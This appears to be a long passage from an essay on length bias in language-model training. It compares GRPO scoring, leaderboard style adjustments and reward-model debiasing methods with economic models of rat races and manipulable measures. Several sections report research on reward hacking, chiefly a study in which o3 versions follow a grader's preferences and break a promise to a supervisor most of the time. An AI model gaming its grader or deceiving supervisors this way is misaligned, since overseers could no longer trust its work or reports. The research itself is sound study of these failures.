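*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical use of similar reasoning. Its developers trained with GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt and rewards each relative to the others. They found that they could predict how a behaviour would spread using two measurements: how common it was before this training, and how far the answers containing it scored above average. They didn't need to know the model's goals to make these predictions. They then used filters and changes to the reward to suppress unnecessary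 formatting and heavily templated answers.

Some models do seem to take account of a grader's preferences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying, for example, that the grader preferred one code style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A model is following the grader if its code changes with the grader's supposed preference, even against what users or developers want.

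Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The researchers also tested honesty with a task the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader valued finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it valued honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

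This makes deliberate padding more plausible, because a model that follows its grader might write more if it had learned that graders like long answers. But the experiments covered one training run and tested code style and honesty. The increase was unclear on some coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may think about graders when it writes code but rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation, where length bias matters most.

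If the reward model always gives a bonus for length, a habit of writing more would be enough to earn it. Following what the grader rewards becomes more useful when different graders reward different things. The simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The method that Højmark and colleagues used could settle whether a model pads its answers out of habit or because it follows its grader's preferences. One copy of the model would learn from documents that graders prefer short answers and users prefer long ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the model pads out of habit, both copies should write about the same amount. If it follows its grader, the first copy would write less, though it might pad again whenever it inferred that a new grader preferred long answers.

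## Competition for rank: training groups and public leaderboards

A rat race needs competitors who each gain by getting ahead of the others, as junior lawyers hoping for a partnership do. It is much less clear who the competitors would be when a developer trains a language model, although developers themselves compete for places on public leaderboards.

### Rivals in large cities

If rivalry lengthens working hours, people should work longer where they have more close rivals. *The Urban Rat Race* (Rosenthal and Strange, 2002) tested this with 1990 United States census data. It is an earlier version of the study that compared young lawyers' hours in larger and smaller cities. In its model, a city with more people in one occupation is more likely to have some who are close in ability, so the able ones have to work longer to stand out.

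The economists counted each man's rivals, meaning local workers in the same occupation and age group whose wages fell in the same narrow band. They also measured how unequal local wages were in that occupation, to gauge how much someone could gain by getting ahead. They estimate that in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, rivals added 2.3% to the hours of professional men in their thirties, or just over an hour a week, and 3.8% to the hours of young lawyers. The effect on professional men in their thirties was half as large in Hartford, Milwaukee and Sacramento.

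Professionals might also work longer in big cities because their time is worth more there, or because hard workers prefer to live there. But those reasons should apply at any age, whereas employers usually know how able someone is by the age of 45. Among professional men in their forties, the presence of rivals reduced hours by about 2%, perhaps because more people were sharing the same work. Where wages were equal, rivals had a similar effect on the young. The more unequal wages were, the more rivals lengthened hours, and this change was twice as strong for men in their thirties as for men in their forties.

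These comparisons make rivalry more plausible than the law-firm survey could on its own. They don't prove that rivalry is the cause, because young professionals may also learn more from long hours in places where skill pays well. Even if the estimates are right, rivalry explains only about one hour of a 48-hour week.

### How GRPO scores a group

GRPO turns the score $r_i$ of each answer in a group into a relative reward:

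$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive relative reward more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose four answers are equally good, but the reward model scores them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 because each is a little longer than the last. Subtracting the average (1.015) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.011) gives relative rewards of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the developer cuts the length bonus to a tenth, the gaps between scores and the standard deviation both shrink to a tenth, so the relative rewards don't change.

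| Scores, from shortest answer to longest | Relative rewards in GRPO | Relative rewards without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality: 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| The same with a tenth of the bonus | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.0015, −0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0015 |
| Shortest is better: 1.50, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 1.73, −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 | 0.36, −0.13, −0.12, −0.11 |
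| The same with a tenth of the bonus | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.57 | 0.3735, −0.1255, −0.1245, −0.1235 |

In the last two rows, the shortest answer is half a point better than the others, and this difference accounts for most of the standard deviation. Among the three weaker answers, the longest now leads the shortest by 0.10 with the full bonus and by 0.01 with the smaller one. Reducing the bonus therefore helps only when the answers differ in quality as well as length.

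Random errors in the scores also increase the standard deviation, so a small bonus would matter less in practice than in the first two rows. But a length bonus raises the scores of longer answers on every prompt, whereas random errors favour long answers on some prompts and short ones on others.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, most reward models added less reward for each further detail, so the pressure to write more should fade as answers grow. The division can also prevent this, because equally good answers then face the same pressure as long as the longest one scores even slightly higher.

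Some variants leave out the division, such as Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that, apart from the size of its steps, Dr. GRPO is equivalent to an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others.

Dropping the division seems to help when a reward model's scores are noisy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with eight answers to each prompt. They argue that the division turns tiny and often meaningless differences between scores into large ones. The model won 57.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons when trained with the division and 61.2% when trained without it. After AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, the figures were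 48.7% and 52.6%.

The adjustment took between 8 and 9 percentage points off both policies, compared with less than one point for the model before training. Training apparently made the policy's success depend more on length, and leaving out the division didn't prevent this, even though the answers improved. In mathematics, where right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored 0, the division made little difference.

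*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a worst-case example from training a language model to make recommendations, where the reward was the share of people who had named an item. If one answer in a group matches an item that 1 person in 40 named, it can earn the same relative reward as a match with an item that all 40 named. Dividing by the standard deviation still improved training in some of the paper's experiments.

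GRPO can also affect length independently of the reward model. Its original formula divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer with a relative reward of −1 is therefore penalised by 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.0025 if it has 400. Liu and colleagues argue that this may explain some of the growth in answer length that developers had attributed to better reasoning. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, so the overall effect should depend on how often the policy is wrong.

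### Whether answers in a group are rivals

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group's average score creates no rivalry between answers if each answer's score depends only on that answer. This holds even though each answer, like an associate up for promotion, does well only by scoring above the average. The expected update points in the same direction with or without the subtraction, which only makes training less noisy. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but an answer still has no effect on the others' scores.

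When scores depend on the rest of the group, as when a developer rewards answers for differing from each other, GRPO favours answers that lower the others' rewards. In groups of two, a simple bonus for diversity has no effect. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a model to reproduce the range of people's answers to opinion surveys. With GRPO and groups of two, the model gave the same answer almost every time, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08.

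Length could lead to the same kind of contest if a judge compared the answers within a group and rewarded each for the share of comparisons it won. The average answer would win half its comparisons however long the answers were, so a policy that doubled the length of every answer would gain nothing on average. Yet if the judge slightly preferred longer answers, training would keep making them longer. Gao and colleagues' result implies that this pressure toward length would be a third stronger under GRPO with groups of four than in training without a group average.

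This competition resembles a rat race, but the answers are samples from one policy and have no separate interests. An answer with a negative relative reward becomes less likely, but it isn't worse off in the way a lawyer who misses a promotion is. A developer can also change the reward alone, whereas law firms could shorten hours only by acting together.

### Developers competing for votes

Developers do have separate interests, and a high place on a leaderboard can bring them customers and investment. One of the best known leaderboards is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula to its users' votes, giving one score to each model instead of one to each answer, and ranks the models by score. Voters don't know which models they are comparing.

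Small advantages can matter a great deal in such a ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on Arena beat the 20th-place model only 58% of the time, a gap of 0.32 points by the Bradley-Terry formula. If the twenty models were evenly spaced, a writing style worth 0.05 points, enough to win 51.2% of comparisons with an otherwise equal model, would raise a model by about three places.

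Competing for rank is not wasteful in itself. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can produce the same efficient effort as paying them for their output, provided they are indifferent to risk. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) similarly models competition between AI developers as a contest with a larger prize for the higher score, because the top model attracts a disproportionate share of attention and contracts. But if leaderboard voters like padding or unnecessary formatting, developers competing for their votes have an incentive to supply it.

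In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length and for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The basic idea is to add the difference in style to the formula:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $s$ is a model's score, $x$ measures a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is the advantage that voters give to that feature, estimated from the same votes. Ranking models by $s$ leaves out that advantage. According to Arena, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

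This kind of adjustment removes the credit for each added word, but it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If better models tend to write longer answers, some of their quality may end up in $\gamma$. The adjustment also covers only the features that someone thought to measure. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, and they introduced a separate control for that. A competing leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

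In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena ranking for Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models. The version on Arena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its answers tended to be long and full of emojis. The version that people could download ranked much lower when Arena later tested it. Arena said that Meta should have made the difference between the two clearer. They differed in more than length, so the gap in their ranks doesn't measure the effect of length alone. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard will include only models that are generally available to the public.

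### Entering the same model twice

Developers can also climb a leaderboard without changing their models' answers. Each model's score depends on a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck, and a developer who enters two copies of a model can benefit from whichever does better. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

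To estimate how much this might matter on Arena, Hays and colleagues took the published scores from January 2026 as correct and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven places or more when their developer added one copy. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes. Readers can partly guard against such luck because Arena now publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

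Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance, and that no model should then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. A developer with two identical copies must rank one above the other. If the lower-ranked copy gets more votes, its score drops to that of the higher-ranked copy, so the second copy brings no advantage. One weakness is that a developer might misreport its ranking, for instance by putting a weaker open model first to protect that model's chances on a separate leaderboard for open models.

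Developers can also test several versions in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some did this on Arena without disclosing it, and that unequal access to the site's data helped some developers fit their models to its voters. Hays and colleagues recommend collecting new votes after release, which removes the part of a model's lead that came from luck but not the part that came from style. If one version writes longer answers and voters prefer them, it will win the private test and keep winning after release. Private testing then works like best-of-N sampling, with the developer choosing among whole models.

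### When a better measure makes gaming worse

Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that making a score harder to game can increase gaming. This can happen where scores determine prices, such as wages, if the improvement is partial and most of the variation in scores came from gaming to begin with. People trust the improved score more, and this can outweigh the added difficulty of manipulating it. Where scores determine who gets a fixed number of places, an improvement always reduces gaming on average.

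Suppose candidates differ in quality and in wordiness, which are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. A candidate's score is quality plus *s* times wordiness. Employers know this and pay each candidate according to the quality they expect from the score. Under standard assumptions, each extra point of score raises pay by $1/(1+s^2)$. An extra unit of wordiness raises the score by *s*, and so raises pay by $s/(1+s^2)$. In a contest for rank, the benefit of that extra unit depends on the size of *s* relative to the standard deviation of scores, $\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

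| Weight on wordiness, *s* | Pay for each point of score | Gain in pay from one unit of wordiness | Gain relative to the spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

When *s* is 3, wordiness accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and employers give the scores little weight. Reducing *s* to 2 makes the score a better measure of quality, but employers then pay twice as much for each point, which makes wordiness more profitable. In the contest for rank, however, every reduction in *s* makes wordiness less useful.

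GRPO seems closer to the contest for rank because it also divides by the spread of scores. Reducing a reward model's length bonus should then never increase the pressure on the policy to write more, but it may barely reduce that pressure if length accounts for most of the score differences within a group. If the answers are equally good, the pressure doesn't fall at all. Without the division, the pressure falls in proportion to the bonus, and there is still no market to raise the value of each point as scores improve.

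Leaderboards also resemble the contest for rank, since only one model can be first, but the value of first place isn't fixed. If customers trust a ranking more once it adjusts for style, first place may bring in more business, which would give developers more reason to exploit whatever the adjustment misses. Similarly, if a developer trusted a corrected reward model enough to train against it for longer or with a weaker KL penalty, the trained model could end up exploiting more of the errors that the correction misses.

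## Discounting length in the score

The most direct remedy is to give length less weight in the score. The developer has to decide how much less, because length often carries some information about quality that a weight of zero would discard. Economists have studied a general version of this problem, in which people can inflate the measure others use to judge them.

### How much weight an inflatable measure deserves

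A search engine wants to rank websites by relevance, but it sees only their text and metadata, which the owners can adjust. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe what such an evaluator sees as

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here η is the quality the evaluator wants to know, β is the weight the evaluator gives to the measure *x*, γ is a person's ability to game *x*, and *m* is how easy *x* is to inflate in general. If β is zero, nobody games *x*, and it equals η. The larger β is, the more *x* reflects gaming.

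The evaluator estimates quality as β times *x* plus a constant, and its loss is the average squared error. Suppose that quality and gaming ability are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and *m* is 1. With the best constant, the loss is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term comes from giving real differences in quality too little weight, and the second comes from gaming that still affects the score. The table splits the same total differently, into the error that would remain if the evaluator made the best use of the data and the error added by using a weight that doesn't suit the data.

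| What the evaluator does | Weight β | Error even with the best use of the data | Error from an unsuitable weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores *x* | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Estimates the weight once, before anyone games | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

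If an evaluator collects data before anyone games *x*, it will find that *x* matches quality exactly and give it a weight of 1. People then start gaming, and the evaluator does no better than if it had ignored *x*. Refitting on new data would give a weight of 0.5. People game less at that weight, so the next refit would give 0.8, and the two after that 0.61 and 0.73. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it.

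The evaluator can do better still by holding the weight at 0.59, even though the best weight for the resulting data will then be 0.74. This works because 0.68 is already the best weight for the data it produces, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm to the estimates, while the reduction in gaming helps immediately.

Re-estimating cuts the loss by 68%, and commitment cuts the remaining loss by only 9%. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is never less than 79% of the re-estimated one, however easy gaming is. The best weight can exceed 1 if gaming is mild and people of low quality do most of it. Gaming then narrows the visible gap between good and bad, so each unit of the remaining gap reflects a larger difference in quality.

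### From websites to reward models

If *x* is the length of an answer, the weight of 1 corresponds to a reward model trained once, before the policy had any reason to pad. Retraining on the policy's new answers moves the weight towards 0.68, but not steadily. In the example, the first five weights give losses of 1.00, 0.31, 0.45, 0.29 and 0.36, so a developer who retrains a few times may do better or worse than one who keeps retraining until the weight settles.

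These figures aren't recommended weights for length. The example assumes that length reveals quality perfectly until someone starts padding, which was never true of written answers. Frankel and Kartik also intend their model to make a qualitative point.

The model shows why discounting is easier for a developer than for an employer. Frankel and Kartik interpret the re-estimated weight as the outcome of a competitive market, because a bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to other banks. A law firm that underweighted hours would have the same problem. A developer can hold down the weight on length for as long as it likes, because a policy in training can't switch to another reward model.

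Discounting is also less suitable for a law firm because the argument for it assumes that the evaluator cares about η and not γ. That assumption suits language models, since nobody wants one for its ability to pad. An evaluator who wanted to know γ would learn more by raising the weight, since stronger incentives make *x* depend more on how people respond to them. When *m* is 1 and the two traits are unrelated, the best weight is higher than the re-estimated one if γ makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator values. The law partners studied by Landers and colleagues wanted associates who would readily work long hours, which is closer to γ than to η, so they might learn less about that trait if they discounted hours.

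The model also differs from a rat race in that, as Frankel and Kartik note in slides on their work, it has no single-crossing condition. There are two hidden traits and only one visible measure, so a high *x* may come from high quality or from skill at gaming. In Spence's model, where the condition holds, employers can already tell the types apart, so giving the signal less weight can reduce the effort people waste on signalling but can't make employers' judgments more accurate. A policy can lengthen a wrong answer about as easily as a right one, so Frankel and Kartik's model describes length bias better than Spence's does.

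### Why padding has to vary

If everyone had the same gaming ability, every *x* would rise by the same amount. The evaluator could subtract that amount, keep the weight at 1 and judge quality perfectly. Discounting improves accuracy only if some answers contain more padding than others.

Padding seems to vary between policies. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, answers from a Gemma policy grew more than those from a Llama policy trained with the same set of reward models. But reinforcement learning mostly compares answers from a single policy. If that policy ends every answer with the same needless summary, the summary doesn't change which answer scores best. Padding does more damage when some answers to a prompt are padded more than others, because a worse answer can then outscore a better one.

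Frankel and Kartik also found a case for discounting when everyone games equally well but *x* has a maximum, like the top mark in a test. People near the maximum can't go past it, so the differences between them disappear. Something similar could happen if a policy made every answer as long as the length limit allowed. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, answers to Stack questions were close to that limit even before training.

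Frankel and Kartik's evaluator cares only about accuracy, but a developer also has to consider the people who read the padding. Suppose a weight of β leads to β units of padding in every answer, and each unit causes readers a loss of 1 on the same scale as the evaluator's loss. A weight of 1 gives perfect estimates but a total loss of 1.00, all from padding. At a weight of 0.5, inaccuracy adds 0.25 and padding adds 0.50, for a total of 0.75. So a discount may be worthwhile even if padding is uniform, although it makes the scores less accurate.

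### A field experiment in Kenya

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) tested a similar remedy on people. Some lenders in Kenya base loan sizes on how applicants use their phones, and applicants have learned to change their phone use to borrow more. The economists built an app that recorded phone use and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners to install it.

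In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, and the economists used data from those weeks to find which habits predicted income. In other weeks, the app paid participants for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change it. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Participants differed most in how much they changed the behaviours that were easiest to change, and Frankel and Kartik's argument depends on this kind of variation.

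In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were high earners. The app used an ordinary prediction rule for some participants and a rule adjusted for the gaming that the economists expected for others. Both rules lowered a person's score for outgoing texts and raised it for outgoing calls. The adjusted rule reduced the weight on outgoing texts by 73% but the weight on calls, which are harder to fake, by only 13%. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts.

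| Typical error in the payment | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | $3.57 | $3.58 |
| Participants know the reward but not the rule | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Participants can see the rule | $3.68 | $3.48 |

The adjustment added almost no error when nobody was gaming the rule and reduced the error by 5% when participants could see the rule. Across all the traits the economists tried to predict, the reduction was 12%. The result for income rests on 90 weekly observations with the ordinary rule and 74 with the adjusted one, and phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. A policy in training is more like the participants who could see the rule. It has no access to the formula, but training on thousands of scored answers has much the same effect, because it reinforces whatever the formula rewards.

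The economists also simulated two simpler remedies. One was to keep retraining the ordinary rule, which came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, another of the traits, it eventually did worse than with no retraining at all. The other was to drop the behaviours that were easiest to change. This made the rule harder to game but removed useful predictors, and it did worse than keeping those behaviours at a lower weight.

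Adjusting a rule in this way requires knowing how easily people can change each behaviour. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also estimated this from hypothetical survey questions. In simulations with a visible rule, the typical error for income was $3.88 with the ordinary rule, $3.64 with the survey estimates and $3.59 with the measured ones. For intelligence, the survey estimates brought no improvement.

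Measuring this should be easier for a language model than for people. A developer could briefly train one copy of a policy on a reward for length alone and another on a reward for bold text, then measure how much each feature grew and how unevenly. Singhal and colleagues came close to running this test when they trained on a length formula, although they did so for another purpose.

### Hiding length from the reward model

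Many methods for reducing length bias try to stop the reward model from using length at all, which means giving it a weight of 0. In Frankel and Kartik's example, this is as bad as a weight of 1, but their evaluator has no other information, while a reward model can read the answer. Suppose reading it removes three quarters of the uncertainty about quality. Ignoring length then gives a loss of 0.25, relying entirely on length gives a loss of 1.00, and the best weight, 0.42, gives a loss of 0.115. Ignoring length therefore does less harm when a reward model is good at judging content.

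ODIN, introduced by Chen, Zhu and colleagues in 2024, was one of the first of these methods. It trains two scores on top of the same language model. The first is meant to absorb the effect of length, and the second is trained to correlate with length as little as possible. Only the second is used to train the policy. Zhang and colleagues' later method for formatting also trains two scores side by side. Fein and colleagues also hide length, but they do so after training, by removing a length direction.

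In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) change the training data instead. They started with 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred. They then had a language model write some variants that kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding filler or removing repetition, and others that kept about the same length but had worse content.

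Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had preferred A for its length. They then train the model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer the original A to an equally long version with worse content. By their measure, 47% of the comparisons showed length bias.

A weakness of this method is that it relies on a reward model, rather than a person, to determine that B is better than the shortened A. Kim and colleagues assume that the model's preference between equally long answers reflects their content, which is risky if the model is bad at judging content.

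They tested the retrained models on votes from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model matched people's choices only 25% of the time. After retraining it matched 49%, and a version of ODIN built on the same language model matched 46%. Guessing would match 50%. The preference for length had gone, at least on these pairs, but the reward models still predicted people's choices no better than guessing. Their average accuracy on the original RewardBench was also close to 50%.

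Policies trained with the retrained reward model nevertheless wrote answers 45% shorter than those trained with the original, and their win rate against a Llama 2 model rose from 28% to 33%. With ODIN, answers were 50% shorter but won only 11% of the time. The retrained model helped despite its low accuracy, perhaps because it is better at comparing the answers its own policy writes than those in the benchmarks, or because the original model's preference for length was so harmful that removing it was enough.

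Methods like ODIN reduce the linear correlation between length and score, but a correlation of zero doesn't mean that length has no effect. If a reward model gave its highest scores to medium answers and equally low scores to short and long ones, the correlation could be zero even though length affected every score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. Their objective is

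$$\text{information about the preferred answer} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{information about which answer is longer}$$

Neither quantity can be calculated exactly, so the method approximates both. The first becomes the usual Bradley-Terry training. For the second, a small classifier predicts which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representation of them. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model, which learns to make that prediction harder. A larger λ hides length more thoroughly but leaves less room for learning people's preferences.

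On RM-Bench, this lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.533 to 0.468. The drop is small for a method meant to remove information about length, so in practice the method reduces the weight on length more than it hides the length. Some of the remaining correlation may be justified, if the better answers in the benchmark are longer. On a set of difficult prompts, a Llama policy trained with the new reward model averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for one trained with the ordinary reward model. A judge preferred the new policy's answers 54% of the time.

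Li and colleagues also report that the policy averaged 66.2% accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, up from 62.8% for the baseline. About three quarters of this gain came from one trivia test, on which most of the other reward models they tried also did far better than the baseline. The evidence that hiding length improves reasoning is therefore weaker than the average suggests.

In their training data, the preferred examples were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707), yet the ordinary reward model still gave higher scores to longer answers on RM-Bench. This is unexpected if a length bias arises only when longer answers win more often in the data. A few very long rejected answers could explain the averages, or the underlying language model may have favoured length before it was trained on any comparisons.

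### Subtracting the effect of length afterwards

Another approach lets the evaluator use length, then corrects its verdicts. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as those it was compared with. Developers use it to measure finished models, but the same idea can be applied to the scores used in training.

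In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtract that part. The reward model needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one ordinary processor. The correction affects strongly biased reward models a lot and others only slightly. Policies trained on the corrected scores had better length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of language model and reward model tested.

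Subtraction makes it easy to reduce the weight on length without eliminating it, because a developer can remove only part of the estimated effect. This may often be right, because if longer answers really are better on average, even an unbiased reward model will score them higher, and subtracting the whole trend would remove deserved credit.

A length-controlled win rate might not reveal this mistake because it also discounts length, sometimes too heavily, as it did with Hu and colleagues' concise answers. A policy that had lost useful detail could therefore still appear to have improved. The results would be more convincing if people had judged the answers without any adjustment for length.

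The correction also depends on correctly modelling the shape of the relationship between length and score. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's preference for longer answers reversed at the greatest lengths, so a straight line fitted to the shorter answers would subtract too much from the longest. Zhao, Cai and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming a straight line, and fit a nonlinear relationship instead in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Even a good fit describes only the answers used to make it, and the correction may fail once a policy is trained against the new scores.

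### Prompts that need long answers

The right weight on length may also differ from one prompt to another. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want more detail than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that methods like ODIN lose accuracy because they treat all prompts alike. Their reward model has a score for quality and another for length, as ODIN does, but it keeps both and adds a third component that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

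$$\text{score} = \text{quality score} + w(\text{prompt}) \times \text{length score}$$

They trained several reward models on WebGPT and used each to train a policy. Before this training, the policy's answers had an average length of 198.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation between length and score | Average length of the policy's answers | Policy wins and losses against the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
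| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% and 28% |

Both methods that hide length made the reward model less accurate. This is expected on WebGPT, where reward models learn little about quality and length is one of the few useful clues. The adaptive model kept its accuracy, and with GPT-4o as the judge, its policy was the only one to win more often than it lost. However, its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o may itself prefer longer answers.

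The adaptive model's scores had almost no overall correlation with length, even though the model was designed to use length. If length raises scores on some prompts and lowers them on others, the two effects can cancel out. A near-zero correlation across a whole dataset is therefore poor evidence that a reward model ignores length.

Bu and colleagues also report error rates on "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data. The ordinary reward model was wrong on 19% of the length-sensitive data and 64% of the length-neutral data, ODIN on 45% and 39%, and the adaptive model on 30% and 47%. But the researchers divided the data by comparing the lengths of the winning and losing answers, not by whether each prompt needed a long answer. A model that favours length will do well on pairs where the longer answer won, whatever the question, so these figures mostly measure how closely each model follows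 length.

Bu and colleagues ran a more informative test on questions from Reddit forums about subjects such as cooking, academic life and the law, measuring how much each reward model's choices depended on length. The adaptive model relied more on length in forums where people's ratings were more strongly correlated with it. ODIN relied on length less overall, and its reliance matched those differences between forums less closely.

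Letting the prompt set the weight also helps because the policy can't change the prompt, so it can't make a simple question look like one that needs a long answer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a similar suggestion that Akerlof made about taxes in 1978, that a government can target its policies better by using characteristics people find hard to manipulate. When a question does need a long answer, though, the length score still rewards padding along with useful detail.

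## Caps and penalties on length

A cap forbids extra hours of work, whereas a discount allows them but makes them worth less to the worker. In the two-type example of the rat race, high types worked 2.41 hours to set themselves apart, although 2 hours would have suited them better. Suppose a law limits everyone to 2 hours.

High types can no longer work long enough to deter imitation, so low types work 2 hours too. Firms can't tell the two types apart, so they pay everyone the average value, which is 2 plus the share of high types.

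| Share of high types | Rule | High type nets | Low type nets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No cap | 1.96 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 60% | Cap of 2 hours | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 97% | No cap | 1.96 | 0.50 | 1.91 |
| 97% | Cap of 2 hours | 1.97 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

The cap saves each high type 0.41 hours of wasteful work, a gain of only 0.04, but each low type now works 2 hours instead of 1, a loss of 0.5. The average rises only if high types make up more than about 92% of workers. If 60% are high types, a stricter cap doesn't help either. Even at 1.43 hours, the best common working time for that mix, the average is only 1.31.

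A cap on hours also removes information, because firms can no longer use hours to tell workers apart. The example doesn't count this loss, since everyone in it does the same job, but it would be a further loss for a law firm choosing partners. A cap on answer length should remove less information of this kind, because a policy can lengthen a wrong answer about as easily as a right one. However, the cap can remove useful content along with the padding.

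### Doctors' shifts

Hospitals have tested limits on working time more rigorously than most employers. Newly qualified doctors in the United States, called residents, often worked 30-hour shifts. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol for the iCOMPARE trial, public concern about how such hours affect patients dates from 1984. In 2003, the body that oversees residents' training limited residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and to shifts of 24 hours plus 4 for handing over patients.

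Shorter shifts should harm patients if the last hours of a shift are useful, and help them if exhausted doctors make dangerous mistakes. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, pooled 25 studies of deaths within 30 days. Overall, the odds of death were 11% lower with shorter shifts, in both surgical and non-surgical specialties. But results varied widely between studies, and the result for non-surgical specialties disappeared when the reviewers left out studies that ran for more than five years, during which other improvements in care could also have reduced deaths. The two randomised trials found no significant effect, with a risk of death 2% higher under shorter shifts and a margin of error from no difference to 5% higher.

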